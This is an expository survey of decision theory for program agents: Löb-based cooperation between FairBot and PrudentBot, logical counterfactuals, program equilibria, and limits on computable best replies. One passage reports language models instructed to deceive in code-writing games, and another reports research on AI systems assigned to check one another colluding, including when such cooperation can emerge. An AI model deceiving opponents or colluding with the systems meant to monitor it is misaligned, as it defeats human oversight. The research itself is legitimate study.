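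Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) combines this rule with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program stops. The oracle can also determine whether a statement has a proof, because a program can search for a proof and stop if it finds one. The agent first applies Nesov's rule. Then, for each action, it finds a payoff that the system proves will follow, and it takes the action with the highest payoff. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up.

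In Newcomb's problem, the system proves a payoff of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Suppose it also proved a payoff of 42 for action 1. The payoff can't be both, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. Nesov's rule would then make the agent take action 1, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the large box.

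This model defines optimality relative to a formal system. An action is optimal if the system proves that it has a higher payoff than the others, and the agent takes such an action whenever one exists. The search for proofs has no arbitrary limit. The world program may call the oracle too, so the agent, unlike AIXI, belongs to the class of worlds it reasons about. But nobody can build the oracle, and the definition gives no answer when an action's payoff is unprovable. Slepnev notes that this often happens in games where the players are in different positions. The proof also works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, but according to a comment beneath the post, the researchers had "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs.

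Benson-Tilsen proved that a simple class of agents needs something like Nesov's rule. Such an agent goes through the possible payoffs of each action in an order it knows, asks the oracle about each one, and keeps the first that is provable. If it starts with 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10, it takes the 5. If it starts with the highest possible payoff for both actions, it takes the 10. The agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. This order has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would also prove the highest payoff for that action, and the agent would then take it.

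Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear how to adapt the rule to probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action it gives probability 0 may raise that probability only to something infinitely small.

The method can also fail when one program evaluates another's choices. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. An adviser looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome. Since the program provably never outputs Medium, "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is a theorem, and the adviser may recommend Medium. Nesov's rule protects an agent only from proofs about itself, so the proof search doesn't define the best action for an arbitrary agent. Soares and Fallenstein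 also ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

Spurious theorems can arise even when the system cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers a suggestion by Garrabrant with a two-button world. Button 2 yields 5, and button 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent presses button 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so button 1 seems to be worth 10.

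But suppose the agent pressed button 1. Peano arithmetic would then prove that button 1 leads to 10 and that the agent presses it, so it would prove that the payoff is 10 and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if the agent presses button 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This result has a short proof, even though pressing a button surely can't make arithmetic inconsistent. The agent therefore presses button 2 and gets 5. Nesov's rule doesn't prevent this, because there is no proof for it to act against.

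Another repair treats the world as a function, world(X), where X can be any agent. Our agent works out which X would earn the most and acts as that X would. It can now know its own action without contradiction, because "X takes the 10" is an ordinary description of some possible agent. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct results whenever the payoff depends only on what the agent does, which is the fairness condition again.

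However, someone has to decide which parts of the world to replace by X. If we replace both calls in Newcomb's problem, taking only the large box earns the most. If we replace only the second call, the prediction stays fixed while the choice varies, and taking both boxes earns 1,000 more. Choosing which calls to replace therefore settles the disputed question before the agent starts to reason. Demski and Garrabrant say that separating the agent from the world is most of the work. Slepnev's agent doesn't need anyone to mark the calls. If the predictor uses a differently written program that is provably equivalent to agent(), a proof search can discover this.

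### An agent that can predict its predictor

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory, described a version of Newcomb's problem in which having far more computing power than the predictor seems to hurt the agent. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor will do, so it treats the contents of the large box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent but can follow this reasoning, and it therefore leaves the large box empty.

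*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes this precise with two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks first for a proof that some action leads to 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

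In the first case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. It is a theorem of ZFC that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. Peano arithmetic is sound, so if it proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic can prove this by following the agent's finite run step by step. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to 1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

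In the second case, the systems are swapped, so the predictor has a limited search in ZFC and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can trace the predictor's computation, prove that taking both boxes leads to 1,001,000, and take both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that taking both leads to 1,000 and can't prove that anything leads to more, so it again takes both. The predictor finds a short proof of this in ZFC and leaves the box empty. The agent with the unlimited search therefore gets 1,000, while the agent with the limited search in the first case gets 1,000,000.

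A commenter on the post suggests that the second agent may be right to take both boxes, because its formal system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent and so it may have no reason to trust the prediction. The commenter still finds the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box leads to 0 and never proves that it leads to 1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein give a two-player example that they credit to Slepnev. A human and a powerful agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand how the agent works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 while the human, the worse predictor, gets $9. The agent's best reply can only be as good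 as the human's move allows, and the human can safely write 9 because the agent is skilled at finding best replies.

Finding out less about the predictor would help the agent only if the predictor knew the agent would do so. The agent could also run the simulation and ignore the result, but its proof-searching rule makes it act on whatever it proves. The agent can't evaluate taking one box without holding the prediction fixed. To do that, it would have to suppose that its program had a different output and work out how the predictor's output would change.

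### Supposing that a program had a different output

Such a supposition is a *logical counterfactual*. It contradicts mathematics, because a program with fixed code and no input can have only one output, whereas an ordinary counterfactual describes something that could have happened, such as rain yesterday. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein pose the open problem of what it would imply about other algorithms if a deterministic decision procedure selected a different action from the one it really selects. They hoped that an answer would lead to a procedure that finds the best action for any agent in any environment.

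In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein considered drawing the world as a diagram in which a single node stands for the agent's algorithm. Changing that node would change the output of every copy. But nobody knew how to construct the diagram from a detailed description of the world. The method would have to recognise a copy written in another programming language and handle a player who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They were not sure that a satisfactory theory exists, or even that it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would fail if a program output something it doesn't.

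Demski and Garrabrant still treated the problem as open in 2019. They observe that we can easily say what the agent should do because we look at the problem from outside, where we can swap one agent for another. The agent has no such view, since it can't observe how the world would respond to its other actions. People don't seem to get stuck in this way. Someone who is sure to take the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. This prediction is odd but harmless because it counts against the worse option. A formal agent may be just as sure that it will take the $5, and make equally odd predictions about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand.

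The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. He is discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory, in which the agent supposes that its decision algorithm has a different output. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents are possible, so no contradiction arises. This is close to treating the world as a function of X, and it leaves a similar gap, because we would still have to say whether the predictor and other agents who reason similarly would also have been different.

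Demski's more recent *Understanding Trust* studies which agent designs *tile*, meaning that an agent built that way would keep its design if it could rewrite its own code. Benson-Tilsen had already asked whether an agent using Nesov's rule would delete the rule if given the chance. Demski's formalism does not explicitly represent time or causality, so the assumption that a rewrite affects only the agent's future has to come from the particular decision problem. That assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor that foresees the rewrite may fill the box before the rewrite happens.

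## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, neither ever finishes. A program can instead search for a proof of what the other will do, which doesn't require running it. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this helps when both players search for proofs.

In a *program game*, two people, Alice and Bob, each submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. As before, Alice and Bob get 3 each if both programs cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, its owner gets 5 and the other person gets 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither Alice nor Bob could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

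The advantage of this setup, as Conitzer and Oesterheld explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), is that we can treat Alice and Bob as ordinary players whose moves are programs. We therefore don't need a theory of how a program should reason about a program that is reasoning about it. "Best reply" then has a clear meaning, provided that every program they may submit stops when it plays any other.

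Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Bob's program always defects, no program Alice submits can earn her more than 1. But the program game also has equilibria that the original game lacks.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Alice switches to any other program, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. In the original game, Alice could defect without affecting what Bob did, but here Bob's program responds to the change in her code.

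LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, both before Tennenholtz. They call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two versions would not have cooperated with each other.

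Much smaller differences can break the equilibrium. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the original program will defect against a copy with one extra comment. Programmers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but they would have to anticipate one another's code.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example where it is unrealistic to expect the programs to have identical code. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fund climate work, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the AI systems that manage the two funds may have different code because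 the funds have different causes.

### Cooperating on a proof

A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analyse FairBot and credit Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. The proof works even if Alice and Bob write their FairBots differently.

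1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. It then also proves each half of the statement, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates with it.
3. Both programs therefore cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

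The theorem that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10 therefore gives both players a better result here. The proofs do not require an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and defects by default, even though mutual defection would also be consistent with their rule if neither found a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also study the reverse rule, which is to cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects. This rule sounds more generous, but two programs that follow it defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped.

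If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because there is no proof that the program cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this is why two FairBots are in equilibrium. If Alice replaces hers with a program that defects, Bob's FairBot defects too, and she gets 1 instead of 3. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. The two versions can use formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems contain a common core strong enough for the argument.

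However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could get 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. If you go out with a cold, you help the virus spread to your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody thinks this obliges them to help it spread.

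Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and also that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot does this. Proving that FairBot will find no such proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

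The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot gets the highest payoff in every column except CliqueBot's, where only CliqueBot itself can get 3.

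PrudentBot could not cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without checking how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a proof-searching program checks only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with the program, and so does CooperateBot. The program can't distinguish between the two, so it has to cooperate with both.

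### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot search through infinitely many proofs, so no ordinary program can finish their searches when no proof exists. A practical version has to search only proofs of at most k symbols. It is not obvious that two such programs would still cooperate, since each must find a proof within that limit about a program that is searching within the same limit.

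By extending Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, Critch showed that both programs find a proof and cooperate once k is above some threshold. This form of the result doesn't give the threshold, and the search is finite but impractical. Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out what such programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

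They also settled what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets a program with the reverse rule, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and two co-authors had left this question open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its opponent cooperates.

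PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. A length-limited PrudentBot has to prove, within k symbols, that another search of length k fails. The unlimited version could use a stronger formal system to do this, but here the obstacle is the length of the proof. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof that a formal system cannot derive a contradiction within a given length. If that proof is short enough, limited PrudentBots cooperate with one another and with limited FairBots; otherwise they defect in both cases. PrudentBot's good results in the table may therefore depend on its unlimited search.

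### Simulation with a chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a much simpler program that doesn't use proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability one, after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3.

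If Alice submits DefectBot instead, Bob's program still cooperates 1% of the time. She gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, which is far less than 3. Bob gets 0.99, so his program is slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program instead copies the opponent's move in the next simulation down. He showed that other strategies for repeated two-player games can also be turned into programs for a single round. Simulation-based and proof-based versions of FairBot can cooperate with each other in equilibrium, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022).

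Simulation has a practical advantage over proof when the opponent is hard to interpret. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run the network. Simulation also treats opponents alike if they behave alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference. However, Oesterheld's construction doesn't generally work with three or more players, and even with two it supports only a limited range of equilibria.

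### Many equilibria and no best program

Tennenholtz's construction supports a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes. He proved a *folk theorem* for program games, so called because game theorists knew similar results long before anyone published them. Roughly, any outcome that the players can reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, is an equilibrium outcome if it is *individually rational*. This means that each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the other player tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that amount is 1.

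Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Alice's program always cooperates with Bob's, while Bob's cooperates with hers only 40% of the time. Each program defects against any other program. Alice gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and Bob gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Alice would prefer equal treatment, but if she submits a different program, Bob's defects and she gets at most 1. Bob would also get at most 1 by switching, so each program is a best reply to the other.

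Requiring a program to be part of an equilibrium thus rules out very little, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium Alice should aim for. If she submits CliqueBot and Bob submits FairBot, both get 1, even though each program belongs to a cooperative equilibrium. More robust programs reduce this risk but don't remove it. Cooper and colleagues show that a folk theorem also holds for simulation-based programs that share random numbers. Without shared random numbers, these programs can reach only some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, which still leaves more than one equilibrium.

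Alice also cannot avoid the problem by submitting a program that is best against everything Bob might submit. An opponent can single out a program by its code, just as the world that punished one policy singled out that policy. One opponent may cooperate only with program X and another only with program Y, so no program is best against both.

One might hope to exclude these opponents as unfair because they react to code. Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs that excludes them, called *modal agents*. A modal agent decides using only what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't. Modal agents treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike, so they form a fair class of players that can still reason about one another.

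There is no best program even here. For any two modal agents that behave differently towards some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 from it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Fairness means that TrollBot's choice can't depend on how its opponent is written, but it still allows TrollBot to reward foolish behaviour.

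Limited reasoning power can also prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow versions of FairBot, each needing a stronger consistency assumption to cooperate. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot reach mutual cooperation with any version that is slow enough. So no single level of caution and reasoning power is enough for every opponent.

Even a program's safety from exploitation can depend on the class of opponents it faces. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit it, because modal agents can't distinguish it from FairBot. A program outside the class can recognise FairBot's code, cooperate only with FairBot, and get a payoff of 5 by defecting against JustBot.

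Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet, since an agent like TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally. Their suggestion is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which opponents are likely, much as AIXI's score depends on the weights given to possible worlds. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is any natural definition of optimality for modal agents that is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy.

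They also expect harder problems in other games, which programs like FairBot turn into problems of bargaining or coordination without solving them. They ask how three programs that can read one another would agree on dividing a prize by majority vote, a problem close to Slepnev's cake.

Conitzer and Oesterheld raise a more basic limitation. Program equilibrium describes a rational choice by Alice and Bob, but doesn't explain how a program should reason if nobody has already chosen its rule. Alice, not FairBot, works out before the game starts that it is a good idea to cooperate upon finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and she faces the usual problem of predicting another person who is predicting her.

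### What people and language models submit

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which each program played one round against each of the others. His *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* list 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

This looks like poor evidence for the value of reading code, but chance had a large effect. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the original winner dropped to third with 34.95, behind programs with 37.08 and 36.15. The new leader had defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators. The runner-up was meant to imitate its opponents if they passed a test, but in the original tournament it always defected.

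Defection did well because many entries were easy to exploit. Another commenter found that nearly all the programs that had cooperated with this runner-up would also have cooperated with a simple defector. Several entrants said they had spent little time on their programs or had planned for more sophisticated opponents than they met. The results are therefore better evidence about these entries than about what capable players would submit. They still illustrate that the best program depends on its opponents, since a FairBot can gain from its ability to cooperate only if some opponents reward cooperation.

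Language models make it possible to repeat such experiments with more capable programmers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from their code. The models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they scrambled all the names in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

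They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing had ten runs of ten programming rounds. In each programming round, the programs played a ten-round game, and each copy could then study its opponent's last program before writing a new one.

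The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round of programming and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many came to resemble tit for tat. The models were still adapting, since only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But they increasingly adapted by rewriting their programs between games instead of writing programs that analysed the opponent during play.

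Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of model became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative type and the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions, so some other program might have done better against the survivors. Cooperation could also have come from ordinary reciprocity instead of from reading code, since each game had ten rounds and the models may have learned tit for tat from their training data.

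*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with plain English. One player, the dictator, either keeps 60 units or shares them equally with the other, the recipient. A language model reads both players' written strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. A strategy called Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Always sharing earned 48.08 and always keeping earned 40.43. Two other language models agreed with the first on more than 96% of the decisions.

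Mirror is similar to FairBot, but nothing like Löb's theorem applies to it. When two Mirrors meet, the rule allows both sharing and taking, and the language model acting as judge happens to choose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge rather than the strategy, so Mirror's success depends partly on having a judge that resolves such cases in favour of cooperation. Glass also found that everyone always taking is a Nash equilibrium, even though another strategy does at least as well against every opponent in the tournament and better against some.

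Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs, including a length-limited FairBot, in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players cooperate, and each submits the limited FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9. In the second, both players defect. The third is a single symmetric equilibrium in which both players randomize among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and get 1.5 on average. When they simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% did.

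This may explain how players could arrive at a good equilibrium, but only for a small set of programs that the researchers chose. Selection over many generations also doesn't determine what Alice should submit in a single game against an unknown Bob.

Full access to an opponent's code is an extreme assumption, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. They worry that AI systems assigned to check one another might collude, which would make mutual cooperation the bad outcome. They proved that if both players can change their actions without changing what the other observes, program equilibria without randomisation lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. Cooperation therefore needs information that would reveal a switch to defection.

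In simulations, cooperation appeared abruptly as programs received more information about their opponents. Suppose each program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. When signals about the opponent's behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program it was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Lowering the required probability to 50% reduced this threshold to 14%, while requiring certainty raised it to 100%.

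## A repeated game against an unknown program that adapts

In most games, players can't read each other's code and have to learn about an opponent by playing against it. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before, and each sees only the other's past moves. The natural aim is to find a best reply to the opponent, but for some opponents no program can play a best reply, even if it is given the opponent's code.

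### A best reply that no program can play

Knoblauch proved this for players who care about their long-run average reward (*Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1994), and Nachbar and Zame proved it for players who discount later rewards (*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, 1996). In the proof, the opponent sets an exam that no program can pass. The version below is adapted from Dargaj and Simonsen's *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020).

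Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and imagine running each one with its own number as input. Some stop and output 0, some stop and output something else, and some never stop. The opponent then follows these rules:

1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ᵗ, the player must cooperate if program t outputs 0 and defect if it outputs anything else. If program t never stops, either move will do.
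2. In every other round, the player must cooperate.
3. The opponent cooperates until it finds a mistake, and then defects forever.

The opponent is an ordinary program, because it doesn't need to have the right answer at the time of the test. In every round it runs the programs from past tests for a few more steps, and it marks an old answer only when that test's program stops.

A player that passes every test gets 3 in nearly every round, since only 10 of the first 1,024 rounds are tests. Its average therefore approaches 3. A player that makes a mistake ends up with an average of at most 1.

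Suppose the player were a program that passed every test. We could then write another program, with number k, that takes a number n, simulates the match up to round 2ⁿ, and outputs 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if it defects. When program k runs on its own number, it outputs 1 if the player cooperates in round 2ᵏ, in which case the player should have defected, and 0 if the player defects, in which case the player should have cooperated. The player fails this test either way. So every program ends up with at most 1 on average, although a player that could solve the halting problem would get 3.

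The opponent loses nothing by behaving like this, because it also averages 3 against a player that passes. Dargaj and Simonsen show that such a pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which one player is a program and the other uses a strategy that no program can play.

Discounting makes the problem much easier because distant rounds hardly count. A player that knows its opponent's code can check every sequence of moves up to some late round and pick the best. An exact best reply may still be uncomputable, but some program can always play an ε-best reply.

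There may also be no best reply. Suppose the opponent defects until the player first cooperates, in round t, and after that defects only in every (t + 1)th round. A player that cooperates once and then always defects averages (1 + 5t)/(t + 1) in the long run, which is 3 if it cooperates in round 1, 4.6 in round 9 and 4.96 in round 99. No t is best, because waiting one more round always raises this average, and a player that never cooperates averages only 1.

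Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, show that computable players still do badly when the punishment is milder than in the exam, where a single mistake loses the player everything. Their opponent runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows only moderately as the game goes on. It looks for programs that would have predicted certain moves of the player. When it finds one, it defects for about as long as the game has lasted so far and then gives the player another chance. At least one program predicts every move of a computable player, namely the player's own, so the punishment keeps coming back. In their version, where a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, a computable player's average repeatedly falls to 2.5 or below, while an uncomputable player can get 4. A grace period for early mistakes doesn't help the computable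 player, because it keeps making mistakes after the period ends.

According to Dargaj and Simonsen, a game allows opponents with no computable best reply whenever one player's move can limit how much the other can earn. Paper, scissors, stone doesn't allow them because every move has a reply that beats it, so a player that can run its opponent's program can win every round. Best replies are also computable if the opponent is a finite automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory.

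### External regret and policy regret

We can ask a learner to do about as well as the best rule in a limited set, instead of asking it to find a best reply. The set might contain the rules that make the same move in every round. The learner's regret is how much worse it does than the best rule in the set. If the average regret per round goes to zero, the learner eventually does as well as that rule on average.

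There are two ways to calculate what another rule would have earned. *External regret* changes the learner's moves but keeps the opponent's as they were. *Policy regret* also accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the changed moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined and named policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012).

Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds against an opponent that uses *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Against those same moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner has no external regret. But if the learner had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

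| Learner's rule | Reward | Best constant move, opponent's moves fixed | External regret | Best constant move, opponent responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The two measures rank the rules in opposite orders. External regret credits defection with the 500 it would earn against a cooperative opponent, although no learner could earn 500 against this opponent. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can get low external regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every move, because then no other move would have done better.

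Even so, external regret has been the standard measure for decades, largely because simple algorithms can keep it low against any opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an algorithm has to learn to defect to keep its external regret low.

The two measures stop conflicting when both players learn in this way, but this doesn't help the players. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that a wide class of algorithms keeps both kinds of regret low if the opponent is also running a suitable low-regret algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is because the opponent would have learned to defect against a constant cooperator too. Each learner therefore has little regret given the other, and they end up with 1 each.

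### Which opponents allow low policy regret

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, illustrate why with grim trigger and an opponent that cooperates until the learner first cooperates, then defects forever. Either first move is wrong against one of them. If the learner defects first, it gets at most 104 against grim trigger, where constant cooperation earns 300. If it cooperates first, it gets at most 102 against the other opponent, where constant defection earns 500. Even if it chooses its first move at random with the best possible odds, about one chance in three of cooperating, its expected policy regret is still about 131 against each.

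Arora and colleagues proved the general result using an opponent that, like the two-button worlds, reacts only to the first move. If the learner has probability p of starting with the move that the opponent punishes, the expected policy regret is about p per round, however long the game lasts. We therefore need to assume something about how opponents treat past mistakes.

A partner is forgiving if, whatever has happened so far, a learner that sticks to one move from now on will in the long run average what that move would have earned from the start. Tit for tat is forgiving, but grim trigger isn't. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that even if all possible partners are forgiving, any learning algorithm will average less against some of them than the best constant move would. The proof uses a game with N possible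 moves in which players score 1 if their moves match and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed shortfall is close to 1/18 with three moves and approaches 1/2 as N grows. Such a partner keeps increasing how long the learner must stick to a move before the partner settles down, so the learner's trials are always too short to be informative.

Learning becomes possible if trials of some fixed length are always long enough, but an opponent that is itself learning may not meet this condition. Loftin and Oliehoek's example is fictitious play, a simple method that chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. If the learner has gone left for 1,000 rounds, a partner using this method won't switch until the learner has gone right more than 1,000 times.

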